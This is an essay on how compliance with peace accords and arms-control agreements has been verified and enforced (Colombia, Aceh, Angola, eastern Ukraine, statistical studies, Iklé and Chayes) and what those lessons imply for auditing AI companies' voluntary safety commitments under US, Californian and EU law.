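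The caches were about 50% more numerous than the FARC's leaders had first estimated, according to Colombia Reports' *The final UN figures on the destruction of the FARC's arsenal* (2017). The leaders may not have known how many there were, since their units had been hiding weapons in the jungle for decades. The count excluded weapons kept by fighters who rejected the accord. Even so, the disarmament was a strong result. It yielded more than one weapon for every fighter in the camps and took less than a year.

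The accord's other promises have moved far more slowly. The accord assigned the Kroc Institute, the peace-research centre at Notre Dame that also runs the Peace Accords Matrix, to track them. Its staff divided the accord into 578 commitments and rate each one as not begun, minimal, intermediate or complete. In May 2025, 34% were complete, 20% were intermediate, and the remaining 46% were minimal or not begun. In late 2023, at the end of the accord's seventh year, 32% were complete, according to an account of Kroc's data from IRTF Cleveland, a solidarity group.

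By November 2021, four years after the FARC had disarmed, 4% of the rural reform commitments in Colombia's peace accord were complete, 14% were partly finished and 67% had seen minimal progress, according to International Business Times' *Rural Reforms Least Implemented Part Of Colombia Peace Deal*. Two years later, rural reform was still among the least implemented parts of the accord.

These percentages count each commitment equally, so setting up a committee counts as much as handing over a large area of land. Some commitments weren't due until the end of the accord's 15-year schedule, but that doesn't explain much of the gap, because Kroc's researchers were already warning in 2021 that the accord was not on track to be mostly complete by the end of that schedule.

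The UN mission that collected the weapons was followed by a second mission, which has also been monitoring the accord, but the Security Council decides each year what the mission may monitor. The council added rural reform to the mission's tasks in January 2023. In 2025 it removed the tasks concerning the special war-crimes court and the promises to ethnic minorities, according to Minuto30's *«La paz no puede ser sinónimo de impunidad»* (2026). The United Nations' *Colombia Must Protect Former Combatants and Speed Rural Reform* reported that the mission also stopped monitoring ceasefires and lost 200 staff.

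On 30 October 2026 the council removed rural reform too, by 15 votes to none. Colombia's new president, Abelardo de la Espriella, had asked for the change and said it reaffirmed the country's sovereignty, according to Infobae's *Abelardo de la Espriella celebró decisión de la ONU sobre la Misión* (2026). Tammy Bruce, representing the United States, welcomed it as an alternative to "endless mandates" (quoted in Spanish in Semana's *Consejo de Seguridad de la ONU renovó la Misión de Verificación*, 2026).

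Colombia's institutions should run its land policy, and outside observers did not prevent that. Since the change, the UN no longer checks the state's promise on land, one of those it has been slowest to keep. Kroc can continue monitoring because its mandate comes from the accord, not from an annual vote. An AI company that renews its auditor's contract every year could likewise drop from each new contract any promise that had become embarrassing.

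The UN mission still checks whether the state reintegrates and protects former fighters. The reintegration programme has succeeded in keeping more than 11,000 of them enrolled, but 487 former fighters had been killed by January 2026. Other armed groups have expanded. The mission's head, Miroslav Jenča, told the Security Council in October that the new government put their membership at 28,000, up from about 15,000 in 2022. The FARC kept its promise to disarm, but the state did not take control of much of the territory the FARC had left.

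### Aceh, where both sides moved together

The Free Aceh Movement (GAM) fought for nearly thirty years for the independence of Aceh, a province at the northern tip of Sumatra. In August 2005, eight months after a tsunami devastated the province, GAM and the Indonesian government signed a memorandum of understanding in Helsinki. The European Union, Norway, Switzerland and five Southeast Asian countries supplied more than 200 monitors.

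GAM promised to disband 3,000 fighters and hand over 840 weapons by the end of 2005. Indonesia promised to withdraw the soldiers and police it had sent in from other provinces, leaving no more than 14,700 soldiers and 9,100 police. In each of four agreed stages, GAM surrendered some of its weapons, Indonesia withdrew some of its forces, and the monitors checked both.

Disarming and withdrawing in stages reduced what either side could lose by trusting the other. If GAM had surrendered all its weapons first and Indonesia had then refused to withdraw, GAM would have had nothing left to bargain with. With four roughly equal stages, GAM risked about a quarter of its declared weapons before seeing whether Indonesia kept its word. AI companies that agreed to pause together could similarly shut down their training in stages.

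The Free Aceh Movement (GAM) handed in 1,018 weapons. The monitors accepted 840 and rejected the rest, for example because they were too crude or didn't work. By early January 2006, Indonesia had withdrawn about 25,900 soldiers and 5,800 police from Aceh. Within five months of the signing, the monitors had confirmed that both sides had kept these promises. However, the two sides had negotiated the figure of 840 rather than estimating GAM's arsenal, so GAM could meet it exactly and still have guns, a risk Indonesia accepted.

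The political promises took longer to carry out. Parliament passed a law on Aceh's self-government in July 2006, months late, and GAM complained that it gave the province less power than the memorandum had promised. The monitors left in December 2006, almost a decade before Aceh's truth commission began work in 2016. But GAM's leaders won elections, and the war has not resumed.

### Angola and Ukraine, where monitors couldn't stop the war

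In 1991 Angola's government and the rebel movement UNITA agreed to merge their armies and hold an election. The two sides were to monitor each other, and the UN was to verify that they did. The UN sent about 350 military observers and 126 police observers to a country more than twice the size of France. Margaret Anstee, who ran the mission, thought it had far too few resources for the job.

Neither side had fully demobilised when Angolans voted in September 1992. UNITA lost the parliamentary vote, and its leader, Jonas Savimbi, trailed in the presidential one. He rejected the results and went back to war. Hundreds of thousands of people may have died over the next two years.

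After a second agreement in 1994, the UN sent a force of about 7,000. UNITA sent some 70,000 people to the assembly camps, but many weren't real soldiers, and many of the weapons they brought were old. In March 1998 UNITA declared that it had disarmed, but Savimbi still kept a large army elsewhere. Human Rights Watch, in *Angola Unravels* (1999), criticised the UN for keeping quiet about both sides' violations in the hope of saving the agreement. Full-scale war resumed in December 1998 and ended only after government troops killed Savimbi in 2002.

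A larger mission in 1992 might have noticed more, but it probably wouldn't have changed Savimbi's mind. He had diamond mines to pay for a war and believed he could win it. The silence in the later 1990s was a more avoidable mistake, and it gave other governments less reason to pressure him while there was still time.

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include Russia, Ukraine and the United States, sent unarmed civilian monitors to eastern Ukraine in 2014. They checked ceasefires that Ukraine and Russia signed in Minsk in 2014 and 2015, after Russian-backed forces had seized part of the region. The monitors used patrols, drones and fixed cameras, and published almost all their findings in near-daily reports.

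Outside monitors in Ukraine recorded about 401,000 ceasefire violations in 2017, 300,000 in 2019 and 94,000 in 2021. These figures count separate explosions and bursts of fire, not battles, and they depend on how much the monitors could see and hear. Armed men often blocked patrols, mostly in areas outside Ukrainian government control, and the monitors' drones were regularly jammed. Still, the fall after a new truce in July 2020 was too large to be explained by changes in counting alone.

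The monitors helped arrange local truces so that engineers could repair water pipes and power lines. But they could not punish anyone, and they generally did not assign blame for violations in their reports. Russia also maintained that it was not a party to the war it had helped start. It invaded the rest of Ukraine in February 2022, and the next month it blocked the mission's renewal, which required every member's consent.

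| Case | Who checked | Confirmed | Missed or unresolved | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland, IRA weapons, 2001–05 | Three-member commission, with two church witnesses in 2005 | Destruction of very large quantities of arms | Some weapons that local members kept | Almost entirely |
| Colombia, from 2016 | UN missions; Kroc Institute | 8,994 weapons; 34% of 578 commitments complete by May 2025 | 277 reported caches that the UN had not cleared | Disarmament yes; rural reform mostly not |
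| Aceh, 2005–06 | European and Southeast Asian monitors | 840 weapons surrendered; government forces withdrawn | Any weapons beyond the agreed 840 | Security promises yes; political ones late or in part |
| Angola, 1991–98 | UN observers, later a UN force | Numbers of people and weapons in the camps | The army UNITA kept back | No |
| Eastern Ukraine, 2014–22 | OSCE civilians | Hundreds of thousands of violations | Much of what happened where patrols could not go | No |

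### What the statistical studies found

Monitors were present in all five of these conflicts, so the cases can't show what would have happened without them. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), Virginia Page Fortna looked for an answer in 48 ceasefires between states from 1946 to 1997. She used a hazard model, which estimates how a feature of an agreement changes the risk that war will resume at a given moment if peace has lasted until then.

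In a study of 48 ceasefires, peace lasted longer after stronger agreements. The features that seemed to help included demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, explicit guarantees from outside powers and joint commissions where the two sides could settle disputes. Because the sample is small and many of the ceasefires had several of these features at once, the study is better evidence that the features help than of how much each one helps.

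Small changes in the yearly risk of war can greatly change the chance that peace lasts. If war has a 10% chance of resuming each year, the chance that peace lasts ten years is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If monitors and other measures halve the yearly risk, that chance rises to 0.95^10, or about 60%.

In *Built-in Safeguards and the Implementation of Civil War Peace Accords* (2017), Madhav Joshi, SungYong Lee and Roger Mac Ginty asked whether the parties do what they promised, a question closer to that of AI commitments. They used Peace Accords Matrix data on 34 comprehensive accords from 1989 to 2012, with yearly ratings of how far the parties had carried out each provision. They studied three safeguards: temporary power-sharing, procedures for settling disputes, and verification. Parties whose accords contained such safeguards carried out more of what they had promised. Accords often contain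 several safeguards, so it's hard to say how much verification would achieve alone.

Studies of peacekeepers, who may carry weapons and usually do much more than monitor, have found larger effects. In *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), Fortna estimated that having peacekeepers present after a civil war cut the risk of another war by more than half. *Beyond Keeping Peace* (2014), by Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon, examined peacekeeping during active fighting in African civil wars from 1992 to 2011. It estimated that sending 10,000 UN troops reduced battle deaths by about 70%, but found no such effect for police or unarmed observers.

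These results fit the cases fairly well. GAM and Indonesia had stopped fighting, and each mostly needed to know that the other had too, which monitors could tell them. In eastern Ukraine the armies were still shooting, and the unarmed observers could record explosions but not stop the fighting.

Newer research has much more data on ceasefires. *Introducing the Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* (Govinda Clayton and colleagues, 2023) catalogues 2,202 of them in 109 civil conflicts between 1989 and 2020, including many short truces that earlier studies left out. Researchers can use it to compare monitored and unmonitored ceasefires within the same war, where the country and often the leaders are the same, but the stage of the war still differs. In *The Logic of Ceasefires in Civil War* (2021), Clayton and Valerie Sticher argue that the parties choose a type of ceasefire according to how far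 along their negotiations are. They tend to accept monitoring once talks have made some progress, when a ceasefire is probably more likely to hold even without monitors.

### Which conflicts get monitors

Monitors are not sent to wars at random. Governments may send them where peace looks most fragile, which would make monitors seem useless or even harmful. Or the warring parties may accept them only when they already intend to comply, which would make monitors seem more effective than they are.

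Suppose there are 100 hard conflicts, of which 60% return to war without monitors, and 100 easy ones, of which 20% do. Monitors cut the risk by a quarter in both groups, to 45% and 15%. The apparent effect depends on where they go:

| Where monitors go | War resumes with monitors | War resumes without monitors | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hard conflicts, 20 easy | 39% | 28% | Monitors raise the risk by about two-fifths |
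| 20 hard conflicts, 80 easy | 21% | 52% | Monitors cut the risk by three-fifths |

Fortna's 2003 study deals with this by controlling for other things that affect the chance of peace, such as how decisively one side had won, how costly the war was and how evenly matched the sides were. She later found that peacekeepers tended to go to places where peace was harder to keep. If so, a simple comparison of places with and without peacekeepers understates how much they help.

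In *Do UN Interventions Cause Peace?* (2008), Michael Gilligan and Ernest Sergenti matched each conflict that had a UN mission with similar ones that had none. They found that missions made peace last longer once a war had stopped, but found no effect on ending wars still in progress. Matching leaves out conflicts with no close counterpart, so the result may not apply to the most unusual wars.

Hultman and colleagues had monthly figures, so they could check whether battle deaths fell after troops arrived. This helps in judging whether the troops reduced deaths, but troops may also arrive just as commanders are becoming less willing to fight.

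Joshi and colleagues face the opposite problem from Fortna's, because all 34 of their cases had already produced a comprehensive accord. The parties had come further toward peace than most, and those that agreed to verification may have been the ones that already planned to comply. Controlling for a war's length and cost does not fully solve this, because no database records whether signatories such as Savimbi intended to keep their promises.

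These studies suggest that outside monitors help keep the peace after fighting stops, since the result holds under several methods of accounting for selection. It is much less certain how much of the benefit comes from monitoring rather than from the troops, money and diplomats that often arrive with it. The researchers in Gujarat could settle a similar question about pollution auditors by assigning them to factories at random, but no government would agree to assign monitors to wars that way.

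## From a finding to a kept promise

In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé asked in *Foreign Affairs* what happens after inspectors detect a violation. Governments negotiating a nuclear test ban were then arguing mostly about how to detect tests. Iklé thought detection alone would not stop a government that expected to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts, 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

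In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) sorted the possible consequences of a violation into four kinds: a reaction from world opinion, a political reaction from the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and military measures that go further. He expected little from world opinion, partly because people forget quickly.

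Returning to the situation before an agreement is a weak deterrent. If two countries agree to stop testing and one secretly tests, the other can start testing again. The cheat is then no worse off than if there had never been an agreement, and it comes out ahead if nobody notices. Avenhaus's formula for arms agreements also implies that even near-certain detection would not deter cheating if the penalty were zero. Iklé therefore wanted a response that left the cheat worse off. He accepted that the injured country would suffer too, because it would have to spend more on weapons and risk a faster arms race.

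### Between the finding and the correction

Seven things can happen after a verifier reports a breach, and different people have to act at each step.

| Step | Who has to act | Why it stalls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The verifier, or whoever controls its reports | Secrecy, or fear of wrecking the agreement | The UN kept quiet about violations in Angola |
| Clarification | The accused party | It gives partial answers for years | Syria's government left most questions about its declaration open |
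| Time to correct | The accused party, by a deadline that others set | The deadline passes | Iran shipped its excess heavy water abroad; Syria ignored a 90-day deadline |
| Assistance | Governments or firms with money and skills | Few want to pay for a rival's compliance | Western governments helped pay for Russia's chemical weapons destruction |
| Loss of benefits | Whoever provides the benefits | The provider has other interests at stake | Fuel oil shipments to North Korea stopped in 2002 |
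| Penalty | Governments, courts or the UN Security Council | Vetoes, cost and doubts about the evidence | Russia and China vetoed UN sanctions on Syria in 2017 |
| Withdrawal by others | The other parties | It frees the violator too | The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 |

A verifier's staff can often publish a finding and ask for an explanation without much help. Further progress depends on other people, who may have different priorities. Roberts observed that a breach of a worldwide treaty may threaten only the violator's neighbours. Middle Eastern governments had shown little interest in North Korea's nuclear breaches, and East Asian governments had shown little in Iraq's.

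Governments that don't want to act can also dispute the evidence. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but it failed to convince many of its own allies. Roberts thought the failure had damaged American credibility for years, though he suspected that some governments found it easier to argue about evidence than to impose sanctions. A verifier that both sides regard as impartial would make this excuse harder to use, even if it had no power to punish.

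### Help or punishment?

Chayes and Chayes (1993), two American lawyers who had served in government, argued in *On Compliance* that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. They admitted that nobody can measure how often states keep their promises in general. It is unclear, for example, how to score Iraq, which invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. They treated the idea that states tend to comply as a useful assumption and gave three reasons for it. Following an agreed rule is less work for officials than weighing the pros and cons each time. Governments also negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and they feel some obligation to obey the law.

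If governments mostly mean to comply, most breaches must have causes other than bad faith. Chayes and Chayes suggested ambiguous text, a lack of money or skill, and the long time that promised changes can take. The remedies for these are better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and transparency. They thought sanctions were costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use. Transparency can also deter deliberate cheating, because a party that expects to be caught expects to gain less from it.

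Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was generally high but argued that governments may have kept their promises without any threat of punishment because the treaties they chose to sign required little of them. They illustrated this with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75%, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music.

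Their measure of difficulty is the depth of an agreement, meaning how far it makes the parties depart from what they would have done anyway. In their model, a party that cheats gains once, and then everyone stops cooperating for a while as punishment. Roughly, cheating does not pay if

one-time gain ≤ benefit per period × (δ + δ² + … + δ^T)

T is the number of periods the punishment lasts, and δ is how much a party values the next period compared with this one. At δ = 0.95, the bracket is about 1.85 for a two-period punishment and 19 for a permanent one. In an example with tariffs that start at 100%, a two-period punishment can support a cut of 5%. As the cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so even a permanent punishment can't support a cut of more than about 37%.

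Downs's *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* later reported a correlation of 0.74 between depth and enforcement in environmental agreements. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that enforcement caused anyone to comply. Governments may attach penalties to demanding agreements because they expect violations.

Each account fits some of the cases. Iran's small excesses of heavy water, which it corrected, look like the breaches Chayes and Chayes had in mind. So do the late destruction of American and Russian chemical weapons and, in part, Colombia's slow land reform. But Iraq's bomb programme, Syria's hidden rockets and UNITA's reserve army were deliberate, and technical help would not have ended them. Monitors in eastern Ukraine publicly reported hundreds of thousands of violations, and Russia still invaded. Iran kept to the demanding limits of its 2015 deal while it could expect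 sanctions relief, and abandoned them a year after the United States withdrew. Iran's behaviour supports Downs and colleagues' account if losing a benefit counts as a punishment.

AI companies' promises follow a similar pattern. All sixteen signatories kept the easy 2023 promise to report their models' capabilities, while several developers weakened their more demanding pledges to pause. Vague wording also left researchers disagreeing about what counted as compliance, as Chayes and Chayes would expect. Better standards and outside advice could therefore fix many minor failures, such as incomplete records or a badly designed test. They would help much less when a company could gain months on its rivals by skipping a test.

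### When an auditor reports a breach

Suppose that in March 2027 an auditor working under the White House accord finds that a company's monitoring misses a tenth of the AI agents its staff run. The auditor reports this to the company's board committee, which is supposed to have it fixed. If the cause is a mistake, the report may be enough. The auditor can explain the gap, and the engineers can close it and invite the auditor back.

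If the company decides that closing the gap would be too expensive, the accord specifies no next step. None of its four layers requires the company to publish the finding, and no one has to set a deadline or impose a penalty. The company could also hire a different auditor the following year.

The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, welcomed the accord but pointed out that it does not specify who decides whether controls are "robust", whether a clean audit protects a company from legal action, or what sanctions a company could face. Critics of voluntary commitments usually worry that the government will do too little. Cato also worries that, without written limits, officials could punish a company they disliked with little justification. Both concerns are reasonable, and a published schedule of consequences would address them.

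The directors on the committee may have a personal reason to act. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, let shareholders sue directors who ignore clear warnings about a central risk. After two fatal crashes, Boeing's directors settled one such suit in 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. These suits are hard to win and usually involve a breach of the law, so breaking a voluntary promise might not be enough. But an auditor's written finding would help the shareholders' lawyers, and it would help injured people show that a company had been negligent. Companies may therefore press their auditors to write vaguely.

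### Legal pressure from outside

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, can act against a company that deceives its customers with a promise, even if the promise was voluntary. The promise has to be likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. An audit could disprove a factual claim such as "We test every model before release", but "We will aim to strengthen our controls" is much harder to disprove. The FTC would also have to argue that customers cared, which may be difficult if the promise was about protecting the public from a future catastrophe.

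The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek fines if the order is violated. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises and, seven years later, paid $5 billion for violating it. The FTC has also acted on claims about AI. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the FTC said the company had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer.

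A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and bars them from making materially false statements about their compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A compliance review that finds a company breaking its own framework could therefore be evidence that the company broke the law, at least for the risks the law covers. Illinois has an audit law, and a legal duty to have an audit is stronger than a contractual one because a company can't escape it by letting a contract lapse.

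The European Union's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which people can use for many different tasks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from their developers, evaluate the models itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers enforce the Act, so the Commission cannot fine a company just for breaking a promise made in Washington or Paris. But the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and skipping a test could breach that duty. The Commission has had these powers for only a few months, so it is too early to judge how willing it is to use them.

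For a company with sales of $20 billion a year, the Californian maximum of $1 million per violation equals about 26 minutes of sales. The European maximum of 3% of sales would be $600 million, or about eleven days of sales. If skipping a safety test brought a product to market two months early, the Californian penalty would probably not deter the company, while the European one might, depending on how much of those two months' sales was extra profit.

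Governments could also make it easier to sue. In Paris they promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, and planned confidential channels for whistleblowers, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Clear liability would make it riskier for a company to ignore an auditor's warning. But the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable for the promises and no sanctions for breaking them, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out.

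### Pressure from customers, insurers, investors and rivals

Governments buy a lot of software and could refuse to buy from a company that failed an audit. The Pentagon has already tried to use this kind of pressure to punish a company for keeping to its own rules. In early 2026 it moved to cut off Anthropic after the company refused to lift its limits on some military uses of its models. The Cato Institute cites the dispute as an example of how officials could abuse wide discretion. A procurement rule would be safer if it named the required audit in advance and applied to every supplier.

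Insurers could charge less to companies that pass an audit, but in 2025 several large insurers instead asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Insurers can price the risk that a chatbot will give customers wrong answers, because such mistakes are common and mostly small. They have no comparable record from which to price a catastrophe, which could bankrupt the insurer as well as the company.

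Investors can sue a company whose false statements cost them money, and regulators can act on their behalf. In 2024 two investment firms paid a total of $400,000 to settle US charges that they had lied about using AI. An AI developer that exaggerated its safety testing to investors could face similar charges. But investors may profit from a model's early release, so they have little reason to insist on a promise that delays it unless they expect a lawsuit or an accident.

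Rivals can also withdraw their own promises, as governments do when they leave treaties. If one company skips a month of testing, its competitors can skip theirs and remove its lead. This response has the weakness Iklé identified, because the company that cheated is no worse off than if nobody had promised anything. It also makes the public less safe, since more models reach the market without the tests. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to allow weaker requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause partly because of similar reasoning about competitors.

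The threat makes more sense for a joint pause. Each company stops mainly because the others have stopped, and if a verifier reports a breach, the rest can resume before they fall far behind. A company that cheated would also lose the benefit of the pause. But the parties would need to agree on who may declare a breach, or one false alarm could restart all the training.

### Undeserved credit

Some critics think verifying weak promises is a mistake. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Declaration lacked enforcement power, and also notes that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk. CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, written before the declaration, argued that voluntary principles were bound to be abandoned, evaded or ignored. It called for an international body like the IAEA to set common red lines and verify compliance with them.

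Verifying a weak promise is risky because readers may take "the company kept its promise" to mean "the company is safe". Chayes and Chayes give the example of whaling, where governments fully observed the quotas set by their international commission, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. An inspector who counted the catch would have correctly reported perfect compliance, and the report might have made it harder to argue for lower quotas.

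Credit of this kind can also delay binding rules. The Cato Institute sees it as a benefit of the accord that public commitments may calm "some of the concerns fueling calls for further AI regulation". Someone who wants regulation would call this the main harm. If the first audits under the accord find only that each company has an internal team and a board committee, companies could still cite those audits to Congress as evidence that self-regulation works.

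Supporters reply that verifying modest promises develops the methods and trust that binding rules will need. Macron told the newspaper *Les Echos* that governments were starting to create regulation for frontier AI, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). That is his hope, so better evidence has to come from earlier promises.

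In arms control, limited verification sometimes came before a treaty took effect. In 1986 the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other countries adopted the Stockholm Document, a politically binding agreement to announce large military exercises and let other countries inspect them. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987. That December the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which allowed much more intrusive inspections. In 1988 each side also measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to compare measurement methods. Two years later they ratified a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, which had been delayed partly by doubts about verification.

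Mikhail Gorbachev's desire for better relations with the West probably explains much of this progress. Still, the early inspections gave both armies practice at hosting foreigners, and the 1988 experiment addressed a specific technical dispute. Other voluntary promises did not lead to treaties. More than thirty years after Bush and Gorbachev promised to withdraw tactical nuclear weapons, no treaty limits those weapons or lets anyone inspect them.

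Voluntary AI safety commitments have already influenced the law. California's legislature noted that major developers had made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice but that their reporting was inconsistent, and it then made the frameworks compulsory for the largest companies. No outside verifier had confirmed that the companies were following their frameworks. But the documents were public, so anyone could compare them, and the differences between them helped make the case for a law.

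Findings that a promise was broken, or that it required too little, may therefore do more to bring about binding rules than repeated findings that promises were kept. A verifier can avoid giving undeserved credit by stating what the promise required alongside the verdict. For the Paris pledge on independent evaluation, the finding might read, "The company kept its pledge, under which it decided for itself which evaluations were appropriate."
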